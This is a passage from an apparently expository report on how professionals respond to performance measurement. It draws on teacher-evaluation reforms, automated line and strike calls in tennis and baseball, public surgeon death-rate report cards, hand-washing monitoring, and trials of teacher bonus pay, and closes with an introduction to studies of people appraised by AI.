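Teachers' ratings stayed high under the new evaluation systems. Kraft and Gilmour (2017) collected ratings from 24 states with such systems and found that in the vast majority, fewer than 1 percent of teachers were rated unsatisfactory. The share rated below "proficient" varied more, from under 1 percent in one state to nearly 29 percent in another. Kraft and Gilmour also surveyed evaluators in a city district, who considered more than three times as many of their teachers below proficient as they had rated that way. *The Widget Effect* had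 described the same leniency in 2009.

The Gates Foundation supported a more intensive version in three large districts and four charter school organizations, at a total cost of $575 million. RAND's evaluation, which Brian Stecher and colleagues published in 2018, found student achievement and graduation rates largely unchanged after five years.

Bleiberg and colleagues found almost no average effect across the country. They also checked whether stricter designs did better by scoring each state on ten features, such as using test results, requiring several observations or linking ratings to tenure. They found little sign that states with more of these features gained more. In reading, states that required only two features did slightly worse than before, by about 0.04 standard deviations.

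Bleiberg and colleagues found no effect on state exam scores, but teachers may have prepared students for those exams, and that preparation could in principle hide improvement or harm. They therefore repeated the analysis with NAEP and found no effect there either. They also found none on high school graduation or college enrollment.

They did find gains in six systems that the National Council on Teacher Quality named as exemplary in 2018: Dallas, Denver, Newark, Washington, New Mexico and Tennessee. Scores there rose by about 0.09 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 in reading. But the council chose these systems partly because their results had improved, so the gains prove little. Dee and Wyckoff's comparison in Washington avoids this problem because it did not depend on anyone choosing a successful city.

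The new systems made teachers less satisfied with their jobs and more worried about losing them. In federal surveys from 2003 to 2015, the share of teachers who strongly agreed that they were satisfied with teaching at their school fell by 2.9 percentage points as a result of the systems. The share who strongly denied worrying about their job security because of test results fell by 7.1 points. Teachers reported no change in their control over what or how they taught.

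Matthew Kraft and colleagues (2020) found that the reforms also reduced the number of people qualifying as teachers, although those who did qualify were more likely to have attended a competitive college. A district with plenty of applicants might welcome this change, but one that already struggles to hire teachers would not.

Congress and many states had already retreated from the campaign when Education Week (2023) published an opinion column calling it a cautionary tale.

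### Why the gains did not spread

Money is the clearest difference between Washington and most other places. In states that linked ratings to bonuses, the bonuses were often a few hundred to a thousand dollars, and most teachers qualified. Bleiberg and colleagues found that teachers' pay did not rise with the new systems, even though their jobs felt less secure. Good candidates have a reason to choose another job if teaching becomes riskier and pays the same, so a district that dismisses its weakest teachers may find nobody better to replace them. Washington could recruit from a large pool, but a rural district may have one applicant for a physics post, or none.

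Most districts also lacked evaluators. They gave the work to principals, who already had full-time jobs and often knew little about some of the subjects they observed. Bleiberg and colleagues cite an estimate that a principal could spend up to 19 days a year on evaluations. Districts could check whether the paperwork was complete more easily than whether the advice to teachers was good, so principals put the paperwork first.

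Kraft and Christian's *Can Teacher Evaluation Systems Produce High-Quality Feedback?* (2022) evaluated a program in Boston that trained administrators to give teachers better feedback. Teachers there mostly considered their evaluators fair and accurate but thought they struggled to give useful advice. The training had little effect on the quality of the feedback, the teaching or the students' results.

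Better feedback can help when skilled people have time to give it. In Cincinnati, experienced teachers and principals observed their colleagues, who became better at raising mathematics scores but not reading scores. Chicago piloted a new observation system in some schools a year before others, and the system raised reading scores in the first group but not the second. Programs often weaken in this way as they grow, and the national reform grew from a pilot in one city to most of the country in a few years.

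Politics weakened the reforms further. Some states changed their laws to compete for Race to the Top money and then did as little as possible. Federal officials had mostly bypassed local governments and teachers' unions, and the unions' challenges limited how far the new systems went. Governors and legislators who had backed the reforms left office. A principal who expected the rules to disappear in two years had little reason to give a colleague a low rating and live with the resentment.

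Bleiberg and colleagues' data cannot show which of these causes mattered most. They drew their explanations mainly from earlier research on how states and districts carried out the reforms, and several could apply in the same place.

### How far the null result goes

A null result, meaning an estimate that researchers cannot distinguish from no effect, is more useful when the estimate is precise. In the 2023 version of the study, the estimated effect on mathematics was −0.008 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.0115. The 95 percent range (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from a loss of about 0.031 to a gain of about 0.015. In the journal version, which Bleiberg and colleagues published in 2025, the upper limit is slightly higher, at 0.017. Both upper limits are less than a tenth of the gain that Hanushek and colleagues reported for mathematics in Dallas.

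The typical state reform, as districts carried it out, did not produce a noticeable average gain in roughly its first five years. That matters for public budgets because American schools spend about $2 billion a year evaluating teachers.

The null result is much less informative about dismissing weak teachers, because districts rarely did it. Economists' simulations had predicted gains of 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations if districts replaced the lowest-scoring 10 to 20 percent of first- or second-year teachers with average beginners. That would mean dismissing only about 0.5 to 1 percent of all teachers, but few districts came close, because fewer than 1 percent of teachers were rated unsatisfactory and even fewer were dismissed. The simulations may be too optimistic, particularly about replacements, but the national data do not test them.

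The null result shows the effect of a threat that is seldom carried out. Teachers generally believed that a bad rating could cost them their jobs, and those with poor ratings left more often, but neither the belief nor the departures were enough to raise average scores. An employer that introduces ratings with vague warnings and then rates everyone highly should probably expect the same result, along with some loss of goodwill.

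All states had already spent years under No Child Left Behind when the new evaluations arrived, so the study estimates the effect of adding ratings of individual teachers to existing pressure on schools. The effect might be larger in a profession with no earlier scoring, just as the 2002 law had a larger effect on mathematics scores in states that had no accountability system before it.

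## Umpires, surgeons and hospital staff under automated checking

Researchers who study teacher ratings have to infer the quality of teaching from tests. In a few other professions, they can directly check whether a decision was right, or at least count the results. A tennis ball lands in or out, a heart patient survives an operation or dies, and a sensor can record whether a nurse used the soap dispenser. These cases show in more detail which mistakes, and sometimes which patients, professionals start to avoid once their work is checked.

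### Line calls in tennis

In 2006, professional tennis adopted Hawk-Eye, an unusually accurate system that uses six to ten cameras around the court to reconstruct where each ball landed. Its maker puts the average error at 3.6 millimeters, while a ball is 67 millimeters wide. Officials still made the first call without seeing the system's reading. A player who disagreed could challenge, and a screen then showed the reading to the whole stadium. If the official was wrong, the call changed immediately. Players had two or three challenges a set and lost one only when the official was right.

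Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions at some tennis tournaments before players could challenge calls. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) used Hawk-Eye records to compare 109 men's singles matches without challenges and 589 with them. The records do not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them. For example, if a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the official must have called it in. They added the records of successful challenges and checked their matching against video.

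Officials became more willing to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimeters inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

For an official, wrongly calling a ball out is more awkward than wrongly calling it in. If the official calls a ball in and the screen shows it out, the challenger normally wins the point and the dispute ends. A wrong "out" stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it. The umpire then awards the point or orders a replay, in front of a crowd and two players with opposite interests. Officials who call fewer close balls out will face this situation less often.

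After a call was overturned, officials also shifted their later close calls in that match away from the mistake they had just made, and they shifted further if they had wrongly called a ball out. Players decide which calls to challenge, so this is only suggestive evidence of why officials changed.

The main result is also less certain than it looks from the two figures. Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and the fall of 4.1 points could by itself be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the shift as a whole. Errors on balls just outside the line rose by 14.5 points relative to errors on balls up to 40 millimeters inside it. When the researchers used only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, this figure was 10.2 points, and they could not rule out chance with the smaller sample.

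Almog and colleagues found no sign that, on average, officials relaxed when they knew cameras would catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 millimeters of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges than without, a difference small enough to be chance. But on the hardest calls, serves that land within 20 millimeters of the line at about 150 kilometers an hour, officials' error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32 percent.

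### What the check is worth

A tournament that is deciding whether to buy such a system might take the mistakes its officials make now and work out how many the cameras would correct. Almog and colleagues show that this gives the wrong answer if officials change their calls. Their formula for the savings per call, added up over the two types of mistake, is:

savings = E₀·w − E₁·[(1 − η)·w + η·k]

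Officials get a share E₀ of calls wrong without challenges and a share E₁ wrong with them. Players successfully challenge a fraction η of the mistakes. An uncorrected mistake costs w, and a corrected one still costs k, because replaying the point does not restore the rally. The system pays for itself if the savings per call exceed its price per call.

| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Both |
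|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes without challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Officials' mistakes with challenges | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Mistakes left standing | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

The simple calculation applies the same correction rates to the 13.9 original mistakes and predicts that 10.2 will remain. Only 9.0 remained, because officials made fewer mistakes before any were corrected. If all mistakes cost the same and corrections cost nothing, the tournament could justify spending about 32 percent more than the simple calculation suggests.

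The conclusion reverses once a wrong "in" is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out". The simple calculation then overstates the value of the system, because officials have moved toward the worse mistake. The two mistakes are probably about equally bad in tennis, but in medicine one is often worse. Almog and colleagues cite a study in which less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed case. A hospital that began to check radiologists' work would need to know whether their errors had shifted toward false alarms or missed cases, as well as how many errors there were.

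### Balls, strikes and cameras

In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above the plate, and a ball if it didn't. Strikes help the pitcher and balls help the batter. In the early 2000s, Major League Baseball (MLB) installed a camera system called QuesTec in some of its parks and used it to grade umpires after games. Umpire crews travel between parks, so the same umpires worked both with and without the cameras.

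Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues found in *Strike Three* (2011) that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers who did not share their race or ethnicity, but mainly where umpires faced little scrutiny. Pitchers who expected bias threw pitches that left the umpire less to decide, such as fastballs over the middle of the plate, which are also easier to hit. The bias therefore lowered minority pitchers' statistics through both the umpires' calls and the pitchers' response to them. A team that rated pitchers by those statistics would have underrated minority pitchers even if the team was unprejudiced.

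Other researchers doubted the strength of the evidence of bias. Birnbaum (2010) reexamined an early version of the study in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* and was not convinced. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how the results change with the data set, the statistical model, the years covered and the way researchers classify players by race. Parsons and colleagues used data from 2004 to 2008, while two later papers described in Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* used data from 1997 to 2008 and from 1989 to 2010. These doubts also weaken the claim that cameras removed a bias, because that claim assumes the bias existed.

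In 2026 MLB let players challenge ball and strike calls. According to MLB's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*, each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. A player has about two seconds to ask for a challenge. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 4.1 million pitches to compare the season up to late August with the previous eleven seasons. Players made 8,447 challenges, and 53.6 percent succeeded.

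Umpires called a smaller strike zone in 2026 than the earlier trend predicted. Near the edge, the share of pitches outside the zone that they wrongly called strikes was 33 to 51 percent lower than the earlier average, depending on the type of pitch. But they did not get better at calling pitches inside the zone, and they wrongly called balls on 36 percent more changeups, which are slower pitches meant to deceive the batter. Overall accuracy improved mostly because umpires moved their boundary inward, with little sign that they applied it more consistently than the trend would suggest.

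This looks like the tennis result, but fear of a public reversal explains it less well. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, catchers and pitchers challenged it 31 to 65 percent of the time and batters 19 to 30 percent. An umpire who wanted only to avoid reversals would therefore have called more strikes, not fewer. The league also changed its definition of the zone in the same season, and umpires may have been learning the new one.

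After a player showed that an umpire's strike zone was too tight on one edge, the umpire, on average, widened that edge for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the change at the start of the next game. Umpires also continued to call a larger zone when the pitcher was behind in the count and a smaller one when the batter was a strike from being out. But star batters' advantage did shrink.

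South Korea's baseball league took ball and strike decisions away from umpires in 2024. Cameras judge every pitch, and the umpire hears the call through an earpiece. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, studied more than a million pitches from 2021 to 2026. Human umpires had been 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike on a borderline pitch when the batter was ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter had two strikes. Both habits disappeared under the automated system. Some catchers had also been consistently good at receiving borderline pitches so that they looked like strikes, a skill that no longer affected calls. All these advantages had been worth only a few runs per player per season.

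Pitchers in Korea adapted by throwing higher, where the automated system was more likely to call a strike, while batters did not change when they swung. Cho and Lee argue that a pitcher can plan the change once and use it against every batter, whereas a batter has a fraction of a second to decide, and few pitches are close enough for the new zone to matter. People adapt to a new measure when the benefit justifies the effort, so an employer may see one group of staff change its habits and another carry on as before.

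Even in baseball, someone had to decide what counted as a correct call. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces MLB's seven years of experiments with the automated zone. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional box that depends on the batter's stance, but umpires had never quite called it that way, and the league settled on a zone that differs from the rulebook's. In a 2024 league survey about how to use the technology, 54 percent of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38 percent preferred human umpires alone and 8 percent wanted full automation. Fans were more open to full automation, at 23 percent, but nearly half preferred challenges.

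### Surgeons and their death rates

Deaths after surgery are easy to count. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates that November. Officials adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were. They hoped that patients would choose better surgeons and that poor surgeons would improve.

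A surgeon can also lower the published death rate by turning away patients who are likely to die, which could make the rate misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 patients need a bypass. Of these, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 2 percent chance of dying after surgery. The other 200 are very sick, with a 10 percent chance of dying after surgery and a 16 percent chance without it.

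| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons refuse 100 of the very sick |
|---|---|---|
| Patients operated on | 1,000 | 900 |
| Deaths after surgery | 36 | 26 |
| Published death rate | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Deaths among refused patients | 0 | 16 |
| Total deaths | 36 | 42 |

The published rate improves even though six more people die. Perfect adjustment for sickness would remove the reward for turning away very sick patients, because a surgeon who took them would have a correspondingly higher expected death rate. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why actual adjustments don't fully remove it. First, the surgeon knows things about the patient that the records omit, such as how severe a case of diabetes is. Second, weak surgeons probably differ most from good ones on difficult patients, so a weak surgeon who operates only on healthier people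 is harder to spot. Third, even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can send a surgeon with a small practice to the bottom of a public list, and a surgeon who fears that more than he values an equally lucky year will avoid the risk.

Dranove and colleagues followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. Hospitals can choose their bypass patients, but people having heart attacks usually go to whichever hospital they can reach first.

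The number of bypass operations rose and shifted toward healthier patients. Costs went up, and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. Surgeons' refusals were only part of the cause. Hospitals also gave some severely ill patients other treatments that, according to a summary of Dranove and colleagues, were less effective and did not count in the published figures. One benefit, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, "at least in the short run."

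In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, finding that death rates fell, some poorly rated hospitals changed their methods and highly rated ones attracted more patients. Dranove and colleagues objected that these studies looked mainly at people who had surgery, so they could not separate the effect of better surgery from that of healthier patients. This is a serious flaw, but surgery may have improved even if the patients were also healthier. Their national study ended only a few years after the report cards were first published, which may have been too soon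 to see hospitals get better. It also assumes that heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have fared like those elsewhere.

Later work suggests that the good and bad effects occur together. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) compares public report cards with private ones, which only the doctors see. It cites research by Chen and Meinecke and the study by Dranove and colleagues as finding that when scores are public, surgeons select patients and quality improves. Private scores give surgeons less reason either to refuse patients or to change how they work.

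### When the checking stops

An employer can avoid some of these problems by scoring what staff do instead of how the patient fares. Hand washing is a good candidate. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) reports that hospital staff know they should wash their hands but on average do it less than half the time. The full study, published in 2017, followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis. An electronic system tracked each person's use of hand-hygiene dispensers.

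Hand-washing compliance rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. By the third year it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, according to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018). The researchers calculated that at this pace it would take about ten years to lose the whole gain.

Some hospital units stopped tracking individuals' hand washing but kept counting how often anyone used the dispensers. Staats and colleagues found that compliance in these units fell below its level before monitoring began. If monitoring had only added an incentive, compliance should have returned to its old level, so the extra fall suggests that monitoring had crowded out some of the caregivers' own motivation. However, the researchers did not randomly choose which units stopped monitoring. Managers who gave it up may also have stopped caring about hand washing, and staff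 would have noticed.

Nagin and colleagues (2002) tested the effect of reduced checking more directly in a field experiment at a company whose call-center staff asked people for donations. Staff earned more for each pledge, so they gained by recording pledges that nobody had made. The company called back some of the supposed donors to catch false pledges. For the experiment, it varied how much of this checking employees could notice, while making enough callbacks to measure how much they actually cheated.

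Many employees cheated more when checks seemed to become less frequent, but a substantial share did not change their behavior. How they responded was related to how well they felt the company treated them. A company that treats its staff badly may therefore need more surveillance. If surveillance makes staff feel distrusted, as it may have done in the hospitals, that need could grow over time.

### Which of these an AI rating resembles

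A few AI checks are like Hawk-Eye. If software flags a call-centre agent for not reading out the legal notice, a supervisor can settle the matter in a minute by playing the recording. The agent learns which call was wrong and can do better on the next one.

Most AI appraisal is closer to the surgeons' report card. Nobody can replay a lesson and measure its "emotional support" exactly, and human experts often disagree about such qualities. The score also depends on the client. A call center agent who gets furious customers will have worse transcripts than a colleague who gets polite ones, and the software can adjust only for differences that appear in its records.

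Agents can also choose their cases, though less openly than surgeons, by transferring a difficult caller or advising the caller to try again tomorrow. An employer that looks only at the calls each agent completed will miss this, just as the New York studies missed the patients who never reached the operating table. The employer could instead follow every customer who phoned, including those an agent passed on, and find out whether anyone solved their problem, which is the equivalent of following all heart attack patients.

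The tennis result also applies elsewhere, because scoring criteria rarely penalize opposite mistakes equally. If a rubric takes points off an agent who fails to apologize but not one who apologizes for nothing, agents will apologize to everybody. If it marks down a doctor for leaving a possible diagnosis out of the notes but not for listing ten unlikely ones, the notes will get longer. An employer can look for this by counting both kinds of mistake in hand-checked samples from before and after the scoring starts.

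## Randomized trials of paying teachers by results

Economists have run trials in which a lottery decided who could earn a bonus for higher test scores. The results range from slightly lower scores in New York to clear gains in rural India. Washington and Dallas did not use a lottery to decide which teachers came under their new pay rules, so the evidence there depends on cutoffs and comparison districts.

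### Bonuses of up to $15,000 in Nashville

In 2006, 296 middle school mathematics teachers in Nashville volunteered for a three-year trial, and a lottery made about half of them eligible for bonuses. Springer, Ballou and colleagues (2012) describe the design in their *Final Report*. A teacher's score was the average amount by which her students' gains exceeded those of Tennessee students who had started the year at the same level. Eligible teachers earned $5,000 for matching what the city's best 20 percent of teachers had achieved before the trial, and $15,000 for matching the best 5 percent. The targets were fixed, so in principle every eligible teacher could earn a bonus. Teachers lost part of the bonus if their classes in other subjects fell below the district median, a rule meant to discourage them from shifting effort away from those subjects.

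Over the three years, students of eligible teachers scored about 0.04 standard deviations higher than students of the other volunteers. That difference would move a median student up by less than two percentiles and could be due to chance. Fifth graders with eligible teachers scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the second and third years, but their advantage had disappeared by the end of sixth grade.

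Scores were rising throughout the district, and the control teachers' classes improved about as fast as those of teachers eligible for bonuses. Without a control group, the bonuses would have looked like a success. In the third year, 44 of the 84 eligible teachers still in the trial (52 percent) won one, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected from past results.

Springer and colleagues calculated that about half the teachers could have reached the lowest target if their students had answered two or three more questions correctly on a test of about 55, which weakens the objection that the targets were too hard. A more serious problem is that half the volunteers had left the trial by the end, mostly because of ordinary job changes. The researchers found no sign that this had biased the comparison.

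The bonuses seem to have changed little in the classroom. Most teachers said they were already teaching as well as they could, and they did not accept that the bonus winners were better teachers.

### Bonuses for whole schools in New York

New York City ran a larger trial from 2007 to 2010 and paid about $75 million to more than 20,000 teachers. In *Teacher Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer (2011) reports that the city held a lottery among 396 schools with many disadvantaged students and invited 233 of them to take part. A school that met its target received $3,000 for each union member on its staff, and one that got at least three-quarters of the way there received half that. A committee in each school decided how to divide the money. Committees could not pay by seniority, and most gave nearly equal shares to people in the same job.

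Test scores did not rise. The estimated effect on mathematics was −0.018 standard deviations a year in elementary schools, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.046 in middle schools, a loss too large to easily attribute to chance. Teachers at the invited schools took as many days off as before and were no more likely to stay.

The average school had about sixty teachers, so each teacher had little influence on whether the school met its target. Turner and Goodman, in *The Design of Teacher Incentive Pay and Educational Outcomes*, found small gains in mathematics at the schools where teachers had the least reason to leave the work to their colleagues. Fryer puts more weight on the target's complexity. It combined test results, attendance and surveys of parents, students and teachers, and he suspects that teachers could not tell how an extra hour of work would affect their bonus.

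### Pay for percentile in Chicago Heights

In 2012 the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal published a bonus design called pay for percentile. Like the growth percentiles that New York State used, it ranks students against others who started at the same level and averages the results across a teacher's class. Suppose a fourth grader named Maria takes a test in the fall. The organizers find the nine fourth graders at other schools whose earlier results were closest to hers. At the end of the year they rank all ten by improvement, and if Maria has improved more than six of the others, her percentile is 70.

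The design should make coaching less useful. Most school tests have to produce scores that mean the same thing every year, so test makers reuse formats and similar questions, and teachers learn to drill them. A ranking only compares students who took the same test, so examiners could write an entirely new one each year. Teachers who cannot predict the questions have more reason to teach the whole subject. They also have no reason to focus on students near a pass mark, because moving up a place counts the same for every student. Nor do they have a reason to withhold help from colleagues, because they compete with teachers in other schools.

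Pay for percentile does not keep teachers from neglecting untested skills. Like value-added, it cannot show an employer whether teaching has improved overall.

*Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of teacher bonuses in nine schools in Chicago Heights, a poor district south of Chicago, from 2010 to 2012. Teachers earned $80 for each point of their students' average percentile, up to $8,000, and could expect about $4,000, or 8 percent of an average salary. Some received their bonus in June. Others got $4,000 near the start of the year and signed a contract to return part of it if their students did badly. A teacher whose students averaged the 40th percentile would end up with $3,200 either way, but those paid in advance had to return $800. The researchers expected people to work harder to avoid a loss than to make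 an equal gain.

In the first year, paying in advance raised mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The estimate for paying in June was 0.10, which could be due to chance. In the second year, neither method had a detectable effect.

The second year was a poor test, however, because an agreement with the teachers' union barred teachers from being in the control group twice. The second control group therefore consisted of teachers who had already been offered bonuses and teachers new to the study. Fryer and colleagues still could not rule out that the first year's result might not replicate.

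There was little sign of score inflation. Over both years, paying teachers in advance raised scores by 0.12 on the test used to set the bonus and by 0.10 on a state test that did not affect the bonus, although the second estimate was less certain.

### Prizes in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 Kenyan primary schools, chosen at random from 100 weak ones. The prizes were goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. All the upper-grade teachers at a school won prizes if its results on the district exam were among the best or most improved, and 24 of the 50 schools won.

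*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) found that by the second year the program schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. About two-thirds of this came from persuading more students to take the exam. On most exam papers the formula gave an absent student 15 points out of 100, while the average student who took the exam scored 38, so almost any extra candidate raised the school's score.

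Scores among students who took the exam rose by about 0.14. On a separate exam with no prizes and mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, the program schools did no better than the others, though the estimates are too rough to be sure that the program's effect differed between the two exams. A year after the prizes ended, the program schools' advantage on the formula had disappeared.

Teachers were absent as often as before and did not assign more homework, but headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions. In a survey, 75 percent of teachers said they had increased homework because of the prizes, but students' reports showed no difference between program and comparison schools. Employers therefore may not be able to rely on what staff say about how a bonus has changed their work.

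### Bonuses in rural India

A program in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh was more successful. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government primary schools there from 2005 to 2007. In 100 schools each teacher could earn a bonus for her own students' results, in another 100 the staff shared a bonus, and in the remaining 100 there was no bonus. Teachers received 500 rupees for each percentage point that average scores rose, above a threshold of five points in the first year. The bonuses averaged about 3 percent of a year's salary.

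After two years, students in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.17 ahead in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which did not count toward the bonus. The multitask model allows for this when work on one task makes another easier.

The researchers designed the program to make gaming difficult. Every child counted toward the average, and a child who took the first test but missed the last one lowered it. Outside teams gave the tests and checked who was taking them. The tests mixed routine textbook exercises with questions that tested the same skills in an unfamiliar form, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on both kinds.

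The bonuses were also better value than an extra teacher or a cash grant, which other schools in the project received. Those schools gained about 0.09 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 for schools with bonuses, and the bonuses cost about 25 percent less.

### Why the results differ

The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, on the test that counted toward teachers' rewards. The effects are for mathematics except in Kenya, where they cover all subjects.

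| Place | Size | Reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville, 3 years | 296 teachers | $5,000 to $15,000 each | 0.04 |
| New York, 3 years | 396 schools | $3,000 per staff member, paid to the school | −0.02 a year in elementary schools, −0.05 in middle schools |
| Chicago Heights, paid in advance, 2 years | 9 schools | up to $8,000 each | 0.23 in year 1, 0.02 in year 2 |
| Chicago Heights, paid in June, 2 years | the same 9 schools | up to $8,000 each | 0.10 in year 1, 0.01 in year 2 |
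| Kenya, 2 years | 100 schools | goods worth 21 to 43% of a month's pay | 0.05 in year 1, 0.14 in year 2 |
| Andhra Pradesh, 2 years | 300 schools | about 3% of a year's pay on average | 0.27 after 2 years |

Bonus size explains little of the difference in results between trials. Some of the largest bonuses, offered in Nashville, had almost no effect, while modest ones worked in India.

How hard people were already working probably matters more. On a typical day, a quarter of India's primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that when effort is this low, a bonus can do good even if it distorts what teachers do. But Kenyan teachers were also absent about 20 percent of the time, and the gains there were narrow. Teachers who start from low effort can do more, but the extra work can be exam practice.

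How teachers respond to this kind of pay depends partly on the test. Kenya's district exam was almost entirely multiple choice, and the formula rewarded schools just for having more students take it. In India, the best way of teaching may also have already been closer to exam preparation, so drilling for the test did less harm to students' learning.

The number of teachers who share a bonus also matters. In India, where a typical school had three teachers, individual and shared bonuses worked equally well in the first year, but by the end of the second, individual bonuses had raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations and shared ones by 0.15. In Chicago Heights, bonuses shared by pairs did as well as individual ones. In a school with sixty teachers, it is easier for one of them to slack off without being noticed.

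Finally, teachers have to know how to raise scores. A bonus cannot improve the lessons of a teacher who believes she is already teaching as well as she can, as most of the Nashville teachers did. Fryer and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Pham, Nguyen and Springer that pooled 37 studies, 11 of them trials. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations in the United States and 0.11 elsewhere, and effects were larger in programs that also trained teachers.

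### Feedback without a bonus

Feedback might work without bonuses if teachers mainly lack information about how they are doing, and the Indian project tested this too. Its control schools received reports on their students' results and regular visits from observers, while a further group of schools received neither. Test scores in the two groups were the same, which also makes it unlikely that the gains in the bonus schools came from being watched.

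Automated feedback on how teachers talk has had more effect, at least on the talk itself. Dorottya Demszky, Jing Liu and colleagues tested software that analyzed transcripts of an online programming course and told instructors how often they built on what students said (*Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?*, 2023). In a randomized trial with 1,136 instructors, the feedback increased this by 13 percent. There were also hints that students were more satisfied and completed more assignments. In a later trial among mathematics and science teachers in Utah, some of the same researchers gave feedback on questions that ask students to explain their thinking. Teachers asked about 20 percent more of these questions, but their other habits did not change.

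A teacher can act on this kind of feedback in the next lesson, whereas an annual report on test scores gives no guidance on what to do differently. But neither trial shows that students learned more, or what would happen if a principal started using the same numbers in appraisals. A teacher could then ask "Why do you think that?" repeatedly to raise the numbers, without listening to the answers.

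### Who applies for the job

Supporters of performance pay also expect it to attract better people, which a trial with existing staff cannot test. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) tested this in Rwanda using two lotteries, described in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*. The first decided whether teaching jobs in an area were offered with a fixed wage or with pay for percentile. After schools had hired their new teachers, a second, unexpected lottery decided how each school would pay them.

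Some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage therefore ended up on performance pay, and some who had applied for performance pay ended up on a fixed wage. Comparing teachers who had answered the same kind of advertisement but were paid differently shows the effect of performance pay on effort. Comparing teachers who were paid the same way but had answered different advertisements shows whether performance pay attracted better or worse teachers.

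By the second year, performance pay had raised student learning by 0.16 standard deviations through its effect on teachers' effort, and by 0.20 when its effect on who applied was included. Performance pay does not seem to have driven good applicants away, but most of the gain came from how teachers worked once hired.

Two years is still short compared with a career. A new recruit may accept a risky bonus at 23 and leave at 35 after several bad years in a row, and students choosing a degree respond to what they have heard about teaching over a decade. The trial also took place in Rwanda, so it is weak evidence about American graduates, who have other jobs to choose from.

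Changes in professional norms are even harder to detect. The Nashville trial was designed so that every participating school had at least one teacher who could win a bonus. If the money had made a whole staff more competitive or less willing to share lesson plans, the control teachers in that school would have been affected too, and comparing the two groups would have missed the change. Springer and colleagues think the trial ran smoothly partly because teachers knew it was an experiment, and even skeptics saw the point of finding out whether bonuses worked. Teachers may be less patient with a permanent rule.

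## Experiments in which people know an AI will judge them

The bonus trials compared teachers who could earn money for their scores with teachers who could not. They provide little evidence about what happens when an employer that already appraises its staff switches to having a machine do it. Researchers study that change by giving people the same work and the same reward and varying only whether a person or a machine judges them.

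Being scored at all can change people's behavior (a scoring effect), and being scored by a machine instead of a person can change it further (a machine effect). If a call center's software takes over grading the same five calls a month that a supervisor used to hear, the center should see only a machine effect. If the software grades all 600 calls, agents also face much more scoring. A company that starts grading its engineers' reports with a language model, having never graded them before, will see both effects. The tennis study measured the two effects together, because nobody had systematically checked the officials' calls before Hawk-Eye.

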